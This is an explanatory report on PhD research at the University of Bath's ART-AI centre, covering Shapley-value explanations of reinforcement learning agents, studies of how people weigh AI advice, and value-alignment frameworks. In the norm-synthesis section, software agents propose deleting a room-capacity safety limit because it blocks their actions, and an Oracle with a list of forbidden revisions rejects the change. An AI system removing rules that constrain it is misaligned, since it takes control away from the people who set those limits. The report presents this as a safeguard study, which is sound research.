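# Doctoral research at Bath's ART-AI centre on explainable, accountable and well-governed AI

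## What is ART-AI, and what have its doctoral students studied?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) is a doctoral programme at the University of Bath, in the west of England. Its students come from computer science, engineering, psychology and the social sciences to take PhDs on artificial intelligence and its uses. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, supports centres for doctoral training as one of its forms of funding. Such a centre admits a group of students each year, teaches them together, and then sends them to separate research projects, often with a partner in industry or government. In the older British model, a doctoral student joins a supervisor and starts on a thesis almost immediately.

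The University of Bath (2019) announced ART-AI on 21 February 2019 as one of 16 new AI centres at 14 universities. UKRI put £100 million into the 16 centres, universities contributed £23 million, and partners offered £78 million in cash or in kind. Together, the centres were to train 1,000 PhD students, at roughly £200,000 each. Bath committed to training at least 60, with the first group starting that September. More than 30 partners joined its consortium, including Rolls-Royce, the Church of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

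Eamonn O'Neill, the computer scientist who directs the centre, said at the launch that it would train "specialists with perspectives". The centre still uses the phrase, and its *Economic and Societal Impact* page explains that such specialists combine expert knowledge of their main discipline with knowledge of the wider issues that AI raises. An engineer on the programme therefore learns about AI's ethical and social effects, while a social scientist learns enough about the technology to assess it and advise a regulator.

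The recruitment notice, the Association for Logic Programming's *PhD positions in Bath (UK)* (2019), offered at least ten fully funded places a year for five years. The four-year programme combines a research master's degree with a PhD, and the taught part comes first. When ART-AI published its 2023-24 annual report, the students who had arrived in autumn 2023 had just finished the taught part and were about to begin their research. Students also spend time on placement with outside organisations. ART-AI noted in its 2021-22 report that six of the nine students then in the first intake had done placements despite the pandemic.

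### Supervision across disciplines

The centre mixes disciplines mainly through joint supervision. Dan Beechey, for example, studied mathematics and then data science, and wrote a thesis on how to explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The thesis work includes SVERL, a method that attributes an agent's behaviour to parts of its observation. ART-AI's *Dan Beechey* profile lists two supervisors, Özgür Şimşek and Emma Carmel. Şimşek is a professor of artificial intelligence who leads the centre's machine learning theme. Carmel leads its theme on AI and public policy, and ART-AI's *Our Staff* page describes her research as a mixture of sociology, politics and political economy, including the use of algorithms as tools of government.

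The pairing suits this subject because a computer scientist can judge whether an explanation correctly describes an agent's behaviour, and a scholar of government can ask who needs the explanation and what they could do with it. It is harder to establish how far the second kind of question shaped the technical work. The 2023 conference paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* lists Beechey, Thomas Smith and Şimşek as authors, but not Carmel. A supervisor can influence a thesis without signing its papers, but joint supervision shows how the centre organises its training and is only weak evidence about the content of any given result.

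### Accountability, transparency and explainability

Two of the three adjectives in the centre's name have fairly settled meanings in the study of government and technology, and a third term, explainability, runs through much of the students' research. ("Responsible" is looser, and generally refers to the care that developers and users of AI take over its effects.)

Accountability is a person's or organisation's obligation to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question it and impose consequences. Transparency is openness about a system's data, methods, purpose and use. Explainability is the degree to which people can be given understandable reasons for what an AI system did. Accountability is a relationship between people or institutions, and it needs more than the information that transparency and explainability provide.

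Suppose a local council uses software to rank applicants for housing. The council publishes a description of the software and its data, so the system is fairly transparent. An applicant who drops down the list is told that their score fell because of an eight-month gap in their address history. This reason is accurate and easy to understand, but the gap exists because the council lost a form. The housing officer cannot change scores, the supplier says the council chose the scoring rules, and there is no appeal body. Nobody is accountable for the mistake, even though the applicant received a full explanation.

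The reverse can happen too. A hospital might accept liability for an opaque diagnostic tool, compensate patients harmed by it and withdraw it after a run of errors, although no one there can say why the tool flagged a particular scan. The hospital answers for the tool but will struggle to justify any single result, which accountability also requires. Better explanations would help the hospital, but they would not help the housing applicant much unless the council also gave someone the duty and the power to correct the score.

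### Who pays for the students

UKRI funded five yearly intakes. O'Neill said in the 2022-23 annual report that the last would arrive in 2023, and a year later he called that group "our final cohort". However, ART-AI's *Our Students* page also lists six people who joined in 2024 and seven who joined in 2025.

It is unclear who funds those 13 students. Neither the student list nor the centre's announcements of its annual reports name a funder for them. The centre's website still gives the original UKRI grant number, EP/S023437/1, but this does not establish who funds them. Companies may be paying, as the centre has used company money before. According to ART-AI's *Joshua Tenn* profile, Civica UK, which sells software to public bodies, paid for Tenn's project, even though Tenn belonged to the 2021 intake, one of the five that UKRI funded. Tenn studied how to make people more open to advice from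 AI, a question in which Civica had an interest, though that is no reason to dismiss the findings.

The centre is also looking for more money. In spring 2026 the university advertised for a part-time manager whose duties include pursuing it (University of Bath, *Centre Manager CDT (SS13533)*). The contract lasts about 22 months, so a four-year doctorate begun in autumn 2025 would outlast it by more than a year. For now the centre remains active. ART-AI's *News & Insights* page has its 2025-26 annual report and notices of an October 2026 workshop on AI and sustainability and a two-day meeting on AI, ethics and faith at Lambeth Palace in November.

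### The doctorates by subject

The student list has 74 names, including 61 from the five UKRI-funded intakes, one more than Bath's target of 60. The intakes varied in size, and the 2022 group had eight students instead of the promised ten.

Far fewer students have finished: 19, according to two ART-AI announcements. The first, apparently from spring 2025, reported seven new doctorates in addition to that of Elsa Zhong, the centre's first graduate. The second, from around the middle of 2026, reported eleven more.

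A thesis among the 19 counts here as bearing on the governance of AI if its main question, judging by its title or the centre's summary, is how people can understand what an AI system did, whether its results are fair or fit human values, how people decide with its help, or how AI affects work and government. A thesis that applies machine learning to a problem in science or engineering does not count, even if the application has obvious consequences for safety.

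| Intake | Students listed | Doctorates announced | Doctorates that meet the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 2020 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 2021 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 19 | 8 |

The eight theses are by Zhong (social influence in teams of people and AI), Damian Ziubroniewicz (fairness), Catriona Gray (AI governance), Andy Evans (work), Joe Goodier (interpretable medical imaging), Beechey (explanation), Jack McKinlay (values) and Tenn (AI advice). McKinlay's thesis presents CAVA, a framework for choosing between options according to explicit values.

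Goodier's thesis is a doubtful inclusion because it addresses a diagnostic problem. It uses generative models, which learn what typical data look like, to spot medical images that depart from the healthy pattern. The count includes it because ART-AI reports that the method also reveals which features of an image drive the result. Under a stricter reading of the rule, the count would fall from eight to seven. A broader reading might also include Alex Taylor's thesis on machine learning in safety-critical engineering, for a total of nine. Deborah Morgan's comparative study of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, would easily meet the rule, but neither announcement includes it.

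Of the other eleven doctorates, five are in medicine and biology, on nerve stimulation, sleep, clinical imaging, prosthetic arms and the ageing brain. Two deal with the sea, one on using sonar to find unexploded munitions and the other on helping a navy manage its sensors and autonomous vehicles. Jack E. Saunders taught delivery drones to avoid collisions, Jack R. Saunders worked on realistic facial animation, and Ben Rogers studied auxetics, materials that grow wider when stretched. The eleventh is Taylor's thesis.

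Much of the centre's published output is likewise chemistry, neurotechnology, sonar, robotics and animation. Of the six papers dated 2026 on its publication list, two concern AI and society, one on conformity in human-AI teams and one on American AI policy and labour. The other four are about ageing in cats, a viral protein, the manufacture of lattice materials and a reaction in organic chemistry. Papers on the list are also not necessarily thesis work. Only one of the organic chemistry paper's eleven authors, Toby Lewis-Atwell, is an ART-AI student.

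Including unfinished projects changes the picture only slightly. About a third of all 74 students chose a subject that would meet the rule, on a generous reading of the project titles. The most common technical interest is reinforcement learning, which appears in 15 titles. Most of those projects aim to make agents learn better, and only a few aim to make them understandable. The centre's name therefore describes the training every student receives more accurately than it describes the average thesis.

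### Fairness and work

Ziubroniewicz's thesis, *Fair Machine Learning*, addresses a familiar problem with prediction algorithms. Developers usually train them to make as few errors as possible on average, which can hide a much higher error rate for a minority. If an algorithm errs 5% of the time for a group that makes up 90% of people, and 30% of the time for the other 10%, its overall error rate is only 7.5%. According to ART-AI's *Damian Ziubroniewicz* profile, the project developed algorithms with a built-in adjustment for fairness, meant to reduce bias and discrimination while keeping predictions as accurate as possible. The project again had a mixed group of supervisors: Şimşek, the political scientist Iulia Cioroianu, and Nick Pearce.

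The two aims can conflict. An adjustment that lowers errors for the smaller group may raise them for the larger one, and someone has to decide how much of that trade-off is acceptable. The centre's summary gives no figures for the bias removed or the accuracy lost, so it shows what the thesis set out to do but not how well the algorithms work. Even with good figures, a public body would still have to choose a fairness standard, because statistics describing a trade-off between groups don't determine which side of it the body should prefer.

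Evans came to the centre after 30 years in the telecoms industry. According to ART-AI's *Andy Evans* profile, he originally planned to study the skills that workers would need as AI spread, and worried that the outlook for labour "may be bleak". His finished thesis, for which Bath awarded the doctorate in September 2025, examines the more specific question of why some organisations automate a task that others, doing apparently similar work, leave to people. Forecasts of automation usually sort jobs by the activities they involve, an approach that cannot explain this difference.

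For *How AI impacts the workforce*, Evans interviewed people in healthcare, legal services, logistics, manufacturing and government about cases where AI had succeeded and cases where it was absent. The resulting framework has three elements. Economic dynamics put an organisation under pressure to look for a technical solution. Operational leverage points are bottlenecks caused by human limits that AI might relieve. Operational execution complexity, which Evans weights most heavily, determines whether AI can perform reliably in that setting. It depends on the data available, the uncertainty of the task and how much risk the organisation can accept.

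In an invented example, two firms employ people to check invoices. One has years of clean digital records and can correct an occasional error the next day. The other works from handwritten slips, and a wrong figure holds up a shipment. A forecast based on activities would treat the two jobs as the same, but Evans's framework predicts that the first firm will automate invoice checking well before the second.

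Interviews are a good way to learn why organisations made their choices, though people can later make their reasons sound neater than they were. Evans presents the framework as a foundation for later theories of cause and effect. The framework also doesn't classify any job permanently. As AI systems get better at handling messy data and uncertain tasks, more workplaces will move into the group where automation is practical. Acceptable risk is less likely to change with the technology alone, because it depends partly on how the system's errors affect the organisation and the people it serves.

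## Can an AI agent's decisions be explained, and how do people respond to AI advice?

An organisation can judge the risk of an AI system's errors more easily if it knows what drives the system's decisions. Beechey's doctoral work addresses how to explain these decisions in reinforcement learning. At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. The return is the total reward from a given point onward, with later rewards often counting for less than immediate ones.

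This process does not produce reasons for the agent's decisions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should trust it to control a nuclear fusion reactor. Their method, SVERL, gives each feature of the agent's observation a share of the credit for what the agent does. The features are the separate numbers that describe what the agent observes, such as a vehicle's speed or position.

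### Dividing the credit

The shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members that decides votes by simple majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that gives it a majority gets the credit. Any two parties have a majority, so the second to join always gets the credit. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

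In general, for a set of players *N* and a function *v* that gives the payoff of any coalition *K*, the Shapley value of player *i* is:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|K|!\,(|N|-|K|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(K\cup\{i\})-v(K)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the amount that player *i* adds by joining coalition *K*. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of *K* arrive before *i*. Party A adds something only when it joins B alone or C alone. Each case has a weight of 1/6, so the total is again 1/3.

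Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the payoff with every player and the payoff with none. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. Nullity requires that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Linearity requires that if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of their shares in those two. Beechey and colleagues write that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but this is wrong, because an equal split satisfies those three and still gives a share to a player who adds nothing. The error doesn't affect their results, which assume all four axioms.

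### Three games for one agent

In SVERL the features are the players, and Beechey and colleagues use three games with different payoffs. The behaviour game divides up the probability that the agent takes a particular action. The outcome game divides up the return the agent can expect to earn. The prediction game divides up an estimate of that return, by either the agent or an outside observer.

Their main example is a self-driving vehicle that reads a road sign at each of two junctions. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. Each turn subtracts one point and reaching the destination adds ten, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have been just as good, because both routes are the same length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle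 off the map.

To calculate the shares, SVERL estimates what the vehicle would do if it could not see the arrow, the distance or both. It takes all the situations the agent encounters that match the features still visible, and averages the agent's action probabilities over them. Of all the rules that use only the visible features, this average is closest to the agent's policy, as measured by squared error. Retraining the vehicle without the hidden features would produce a different agent, and a placeholder such as zero would not work because the agent has never learned that it means "missing".

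If the vehicle sees neither feature, it could be at either junction, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction. At the first junction, the two features together raise the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and each gets half the increase.

The explanation of outcomes assumes that the vehicle has partial information only at the junction in question and full information elsewhere. Missing information makes no difference at the first junction, where the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. At the second, a vehicle that sees nothing turns the wrong way half the time, and its expected return drops from 9 to 4. For predictions, an observer who knows nothing would estimate a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers that estimate to 8, and seeing the second raises it to 9.

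| Credit to each feature (arrow and distance get equal shares) | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the vehicle turns but does not affect how well the vehicle performs. A single score for the sign's "importance" would hide this difference.

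Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work left outcomes unexplained. Most of it applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley explanations, either to the agent's policy, which explains its behaviour, or to its estimate of the return, which explains its predictions. Neither use measures how much return the agent would lose by acting on less information. In Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every position and no square gets credit for the prediction. But when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block, those two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might lose.

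The explanations are also local, meaning that each applies to one state. Averaging those for behaviour or prediction can't produce a general ranking of features, because Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average over the states the agent visits is always zero. In the road example, the arrow adds 0.25 to the probability of a right turn at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second.

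### Learning the values instead of calculating them

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 36 have almost 69 billion. Each subset also requires an average over the agent's possible states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train neural networks to estimate the values, a method they call FastSVERL.

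To explain behaviour, the first network predicts the agent's action probabilities from states with some features masked. Different states can look identical once masked, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the quantity SVERL uses. A second network learns to give each feature a share, so that the shares in any group of features add up as closely as possible to the change that the group produces. A final correction makes all the shares add up to the right total. Once trained, the second network can explain a new decision almost immediately. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network to estimate the return under partial information.

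Beechey and Şimşek checked the method's accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. That is a good result, although an error just under 0.01 would put a typical value off by about 0.1, which would matter for a share of 0.25. Errors in the first network also carried over into later ones. A variant that replaces the first network with randomly sampled states avoided this problem and halved the total training time.

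In a separate test on grids of different sizes, adding states made training longer but adding features hardly did. This is encouraging because adding features quickly makes the exact calculation infeasible. The largest Mastermind game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and training took about as many updates as it did for games with 24 and 30 features. No one can calculate the exact values for a game that large, so the Mastermind result shows that training remains manageable and stable, but not that the explanations are correct.

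Explanations can also go out of date if an agent keeps learning after deployment. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and the explanation networks together, errors jumped as the agent improved, unless the explanation networks were updated at least ten times for each update to the agent.

### Do the values answer the user's question?

The main objection to Shapley explanations is that they depend on how the method treats missing features. Beechey and colleagues' own example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one vehicle follows only the arrow and guesses when the arrow is hidden, while another can use either the arrow or the distance. If the calculation uses what each vehicle would really do, the arrow gets all the credit for the first vehicle and half for the second. SVERL's averaging gives the arrow half the credit in both cases. An observer can infer from the distance which junction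 the vehicle has reached, so SVERL gives the distance credit even if the vehicle ignores it.

An alternative approach gives no credit to a feature the agent ignores. It fills in the missing value with one drawn from the agent's other experience, regardless of what the visible features show. Beechey and colleagues reply that this can create impossible situations, such as a sign that points right and gives a distance of 2 miles, and that an agent's response to an impossible situation means little. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some extent, so truly ignored features are rare. Their framework works with either approach, and they stress that users must understand which one they are using.

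This answer works well for a developer who wants to know what information goes with a decision. It works less well for an investigator who wants to know whether a system used a particular fact, such as an applicant's age, because SVERL's usual approach could give age credit just for being correlated with something else the system used.

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining particular behaviours of reinforcement learning agents, raises a different concern about outcome explanations. These explanations measure only how much knowing a feature helps the agent earn return. A feature can be central to how the environment works and still score zero if knowing it would not improve the agent's decisions. *BXRL* proposes replacing return with a measure of whatever behaviour the user cares about, while keeping the Shapley calculation. This makes the explanation more relevant to the user, but someone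 still has to decide what happens when a feature is missing.

Beechey and colleagues also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning. People can easily misread the values, as the researchers themselves did. In their 2023 conference paper, they accidentally swapped the values for two coordinates in a taxi game and interpreted the swapped values, an error they later corrected. Other users could probably also find plausible explanations for wrong values, since the method's inventors did. Beechey and Şimşek call for formal user studies, which they have not yet carried out.

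### Following human and AI advisors

Other ART-AI students have studied how people use AI advice, though not with SVERL explanations. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons for following others: treating their advice as evidence about the right answer (informational influence) and wanting to fit in or win approval (normative influence). ART-AI's *Elsa Zhong* profile describes the paper's experiments as part of Zhong's doctoral project.

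In the first experiment, 60 American adults without a computer science background played an assistant physician choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. They learned one symptom and saw diagnoses from one to three advisors, labelled as human or AI clinicians. The symptom pointed to the correct diagnosis two-thirds of the time, and each advisor was equally accurate. Because every piece of evidence was equally reliable, Zhong and colleagues could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how confident a participant should be, and treat any extra weight participants gave to human advice as normative influence.

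Participants generally followed the evidence. When it favoured one disease with a probability of 89%, they chose that disease 90% of the time. But they stuck with the diagnosis their own symptom suggested 84% of the time when human advisors supported it, compared with 78% when AI advisors did. The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced (69% compared with 57%) and disappeared when the evidence was strongest.

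A statistical model then estimated the weight that participants gave to each source, with 1 as the correct weight under Bayes' theorem. They gave human advice a weight of 1.00, AI advice 0.87 and their own symptom 1.41. Their main error was therefore to trust their own information too much, and they were far from blindly obeying either kind of advisor.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that human and AI advice had similar informational influence, but they acknowledge that their test could rule out only a large difference. The label "normative" is also questionable, because participants faced no social pressure and some may simply have doubted that the AI clinicians were as accurate as described in the instructions.

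The second experiment, with 50 participants, varied the advisors' accuracy and displayed it in a bar chart for every case. Three advisors of one kind, human or AI, opposed a single advisor of the other. The preference for humans disappeared, and human and AI advice each had a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.72 for the participant's own symptom. Participants did pay attention to accuracy, siding with the majority about 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone advisor and about 32% of the time when they were less accurate.

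However, participants used the evidence as a whole poorly. They chose the likelier disease 68% of the time, whether its probability was 56% or 99%. At 99%, always choosing the likelier disease would have been right 99 times out of 100, compared with about 68 for the participants. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra figures overloaded people, though they did not test this explanation. Inattention among online participants could also have contributed.

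The participants were laypeople making imaginary diagnoses, so doctors might respond differently. The experiments also left out rank, which can matter a great deal in a hospital. Zhong's project included two more studies on authority.

### Trying to improve the use of advice

According to ART-AI, Tenn originally aimed to make people more open to AI advice because of a worry that they overrate their own judgement. Bath awarded Tenn the doctorate in July 2026 for the thesis *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques*, which gives equal attention to people who rely on AI too much. Addressing both problems is a better goal than openness alone, since being open to bad advice makes decisions worse.

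Tenn calls the goal calibration, which means using the AI system's advice more when it outperforms the person and less when the person does better. Macro-level calibration is relying on the advice the right amount across all decisions, while micro-level calibration is relying on it in the right cases. Someone who accepts 80% of a system's recommendations might be relying on it the right amount overall, even if most of the recommendations they reject are good.

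Two experiments showed that Tenn could measure the levels separately and that people could calibrate to some extent from case to case. But three interventions, each with a different type of feedback, improved neither calibration nor performance. Tenn then simulated a range of rules for taking advice. Most would have improved on what people did, and those closest to case-by-case calibration worked best. Finally, Tenn gave participants some of these rules as "meta-advice", or guidance on how much weight to give the algorithm. Two of the rules improved case-by-case calibration but not performance. Reliance that looks better therefore does not guarantee better decisions, although the result does not exclude a small benefit.

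People can learn how far to trust an AI system's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to predict whether an AI system was correct, and varied how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Participants learned to adjust even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Their task was easier than Tenn's in that they only had to judge the AI system. A person deciding whether to take its advice must also judge how reliable their own opinion is, and in both of Zhong's experiments participants gave more weight to their own information than to advice.

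### Does a human reviewer make an AI decision safe?

These results are evidence against the assumption that a human reviewer makes an AI decision safe. A reviewer reduces errors only if they correct more than they introduce. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects five of those but also overturns nine of the 90 correct ones. The number of errors rises from 10 to 14.

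Reviewers who trust AI too much fail in the opposite way, by approving errors they should have caught. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports an experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by its guidance. Choosing reviewers who are enthusiastic about AI could therefore make review less effective.

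SVERL shows which features influenced an action, but a reviewer needs to know whether the action was right. An explanation might help if it exposed reliance on an irrelevant feature, or it might be one more set of figures to weigh, like the accuracy charts in Zhong's second experiment. None of these studies tested professionals reviewing real decisions, so they do not show how often review fails in practice. An organisation could find out by taking cases with known answers and comparing the errors of the system alone, the reviewers alone and the two together. Even if review did not reduce errors, a reviewer with the power to change a decision could still improve accountability by giving the person affected someone to question.

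## Can values and rules be written so that machines apply them?

Developers can write down in advance the rules or values an AI system should apply, rather than rely on a reviewer to catch its bad decisions. Two Bath researchers, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget, brought to ART-AI their research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents governed by explicit permissions, obligations and prohibitions.

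### Rules that software agents can help to change

Researchers in this field call a formal set of norms an institution. *Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) describes an institution as a set of rules that classifies some of an agent's actions as correct or incorrect and records the resulting situation.

The Bath group's example is a building with several rooms. Under one rule, entering a room counts as arriving there, which adds the agent to the room's occupants and gives it permission to leave. Another rule records a violation if the room is over capacity. The institution could also impose an obligation, such as leaving by noon, and record a violation if the agent stays longer. It can also give agents powers, which determine whether an action has any official effect. If only a manager has the power to book a room, anyone else can fill in the form, but this won't book the room.

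Rules like these go out of date, and usually a human designer has to notice and fix them. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) proposed letting the agents request changes, for example when obeying the rules causes a conflict or when breaking them is repeatedly the rational choice. They drew on Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, including that people affected by rules should help make them.

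In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (2023), Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues built part of this system and tested it on the rooms. In one test, a badly designed rule meant that the first agent to enter a room committed a violation. That agent left and complained to a synthesiser, an agent that revises rules for a group of other agents. The synthesiser took a record of up to seven steps, marked the violation as an unwanted result, and used a logic-based learning program to look for a rule change that would prevent it. The other synthesisers then voted on the change, and an agent called the Oracle made the final decision using a list of revisions it must not accept.

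The researchers ran four tests eight times each. The system deleted the early-arrival rule in six runs of the first test and restored a missing rule in five runs of the second. In every run of the last two tests, it succeeded, adding an exception that let a room exceed its capacity during a meeting in the third and fixing two faults at once in the fourth. The other runs failed because each synthesiser had access to only the part of the record that concerned its own agents.

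In the capacity test, some proposed revisions would have deleted the limit, and the Oracle rejected them. Without this safeguard, the agents could remove a safety limit just because it blocked their actions, since they treat any violation they encounter as a fault in the rules. Someone must still decide in advance which rules the agents cannot change.

The tests used only eight ordinary agents, and the researchers marked by hand which rules the program could revise, because a wider search would have taken too long. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) cites a proof that finding even one conditional norm that correctly classifies past behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

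Bath awarded Morris Martin a doctorate in June 2024 for *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems*, which De Vos and Padget supervised. The thesis was not ART-AI doctoral research. Its record shows no link to the centre, and it is not among the 19 theses that ART-AI has announced.

### What value alignment means

A rule can specify what an agent should do without representing the purpose behind it. Jack McKinlay, an ART-AI student from the 2021 intake, worked on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems' decisions reflect human values. McKinlay wrote a review of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), with supervisors De Vos, Janina Hoffmann and Andreas Theodorou.

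Their database search returned 734 papers. After screening these and adding 44 from bibliographies, they had 172. One person labelled passages from the abstracts, introductions and conclusions, then read 85 of the papers in full and labelled those too. The researchers grouped the labels into categories and the categories into six themes:

- the reasons for pursuing value alignment and the approaches to it
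- the challenges, such as expressing priorities and reconciling ethical systems
- values themselves, including how they vary with context and change over time
- how people and machines learn and reason about values
- how people and AI agents work together
- how developers design and test aligned systems

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The aim is to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, while coping with the cognitive limits of both people and agents and balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. This definition usefully corrects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it alone, but it offers little help in judging whether a particular system is aligned.

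Only one person labelled the papers, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have found the same themes. The search stopped at November 2023, so the review misses most of the research on today's language models. The researchers also favoured technical implementations over work on governance when choosing papers to read in full, which probably left the political part of their definition with less support than the rest.

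### How CAVA chooses between options

McKinlay's method, CAVA, is an argumentation framework, a formal system that uses the attacks between arguments to work out which ones can be accepted. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues explain it in *CAVA* using the example of an automatic garden sprinkler.

The designer starts with the values, which are abstract aims that no one can measure directly. The sprinkler has two: functioning, which means keeping the garden watered, and conservation, which means saving water. Each value needs at least one observable feature to stand in for it, so the designer uses whether the garden is watered and how much water the sprinkler uses. The sprinkler's options are to turn on or stay off, and each option leads to one state of each feature. If it turns on, the garden is watered and the sprinkler uses some water. If it stays off, the garden is not watered and it uses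 none. (The list printed in the paper contains a labelling slip that makes "not watered" an effect of turning on, but the surrounding text gives the correct version.)

Influences link each feature to the value it represents, and each value to a root value at the top. The root can stand for a single ultimate value or mark the point where the designer stops modelling. Preference orderings rank the possible states and the values. For example, a watered garden ranks higher for functioning, using no water ranks higher for conservation, and the designer ranks functioning above conservation at the root. A designer can leave two values unranked if neither clearly matters more.

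A CAVA argument consists of an option, a feature and the chain of influences from that feature to the root. The sprinkler has two options and two features, so it has four arguments, including weak ones such as turning on to save water. Two arguments can conflict wherever their chains meet. One attacks the other if a preference ordering exists at that point and does not favour the other. An argument is acceptable if it can attack every argument that attacks it.

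In dry weather, the argument for turning the sprinkler on to water the garden defeats the argument for leaving it off, because a watered garden is preferred under the value of functioning. It also defeats the argument for leaving the sprinkler off to save water, because functioning ranks above conservation. The argument for watering is therefore the only acceptable one, so the sprinkler turns on.

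A context can change the decision. Each context has conditions that activate it and a list of things to add to the model or remove from it, and more specific contexts override more general ones. In the rain context, the garden is watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and functioning no longer ranks above conservation. Both options now have an acceptable argument based on the garden, but only staying off also has one based on saving water. In CAVA's terms, turning on is "credulously acceptable", or worth considering, because at least one acceptable argument supports it. Staying off is "sceptically acceptable", or ideal, because it satisfies every value that has an acceptable argument, so the sprinkler stays off.

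The second change is essential, as applying CAVA's definitions to the other two combinations shows.

| Weather and ranking | Turn on | Stay off |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, functioning first (in the paper) | Ideal | Not acceptable |
| Dry, no ranking | Worth considering | Worth considering |
| Rain, functioning first | Ideal | Ideal |
| Rain, no ranking (in the paper) | Worth considering | Ideal |

If functioning still ranked first in the rain, CAVA would treat the options as equally good, even though one wastes water. The higher-ranked value would block the argument for saving water, although neither option would improve functioning. A person would probably see at once that options that tie on the first value should be compared on the second, but CAVA's designer has to write that rule in.

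### From policy documents to decisions

Writing out every value by hand would take a long time, and policy documents already contain many of them. McKinlay's thesis, *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026), therefore combines two systems into one called CAVA Bodega. CAVA Press uses a language model to extract values from policy text. CAVA Reasoning then uses argumentation to choose between options, and it handles changing contexts and several groups of stakeholders. According to the thesis, CAVA Bodega is the first complete pipeline from policy text to a decision with an explanation. Researchers call this design neuro-symbolic because it joins a neural network to explicit logical rules.

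The thesis abstract reports working software and public datasets and concludes that the approach is viable. It gives no figures for how accurately CAVA Press extracts values or how often the final decisions match people's judgements. The abstract is therefore evidence that such a system can be built, but a public body would need those figures before using one.

Research on a related task suggests how many errors to expect. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) tested software that labels the values expressed in debates, using ten basic values. The best system found 91% of the values that human annotators had identified, but about a quarter of the labels it applied were wrong. On a score combining both measures, it got 0.82, compared with 0.64 for simply asking a language model for the labels. Error rates could be higher or lower for policy documents.

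A single extraction error can lead to harmful decisions, because the reasoning that follows treats the extracted values as correct. For example, if the language model misreads a gardening policy and ranks conservation above functioning, CAVA would leave the sprinkler off in dry weather and let the plants die, and its explanation would still be clear and logically valid.

This example also helps explain the thesis's finding that making the symbolic parts interpretable does not automatically make the whole system explainable. A user could follow every step from the ranking to the decision and still not know why the language model interpreted the policy as it did. Showing the passage behind each extracted value would help a reviewer catch mistakes, but it would not reveal how the model arrived at its interpretation.

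### Should people write values down or let machines learn them?

The main alternative is to train an AI system on human judgements or preferences. McKinlay and colleagues object that values learned this way are hard to inspect. SVERL can show which features influence a trained agent's actions, but not which values the agent has learned. With CAVA, an auditor can read and challenge the ranking.

Someone still has to choose which values and rules to write. In the sprinkler example, the designer chose everything. Taking values from a policy gives some of that choice to the people who wrote it, which is reasonable if they have the authority to set priorities, but it also gives some to the language model. *OmouAI* (2026), which similarly combines a language model with argumentation to debate policy, warns that its arguments reflect the model's biases as well as the values of the stakeholders it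 represents. When values are learned, the choice is less visible, but developers still decide whose judgements to collect.

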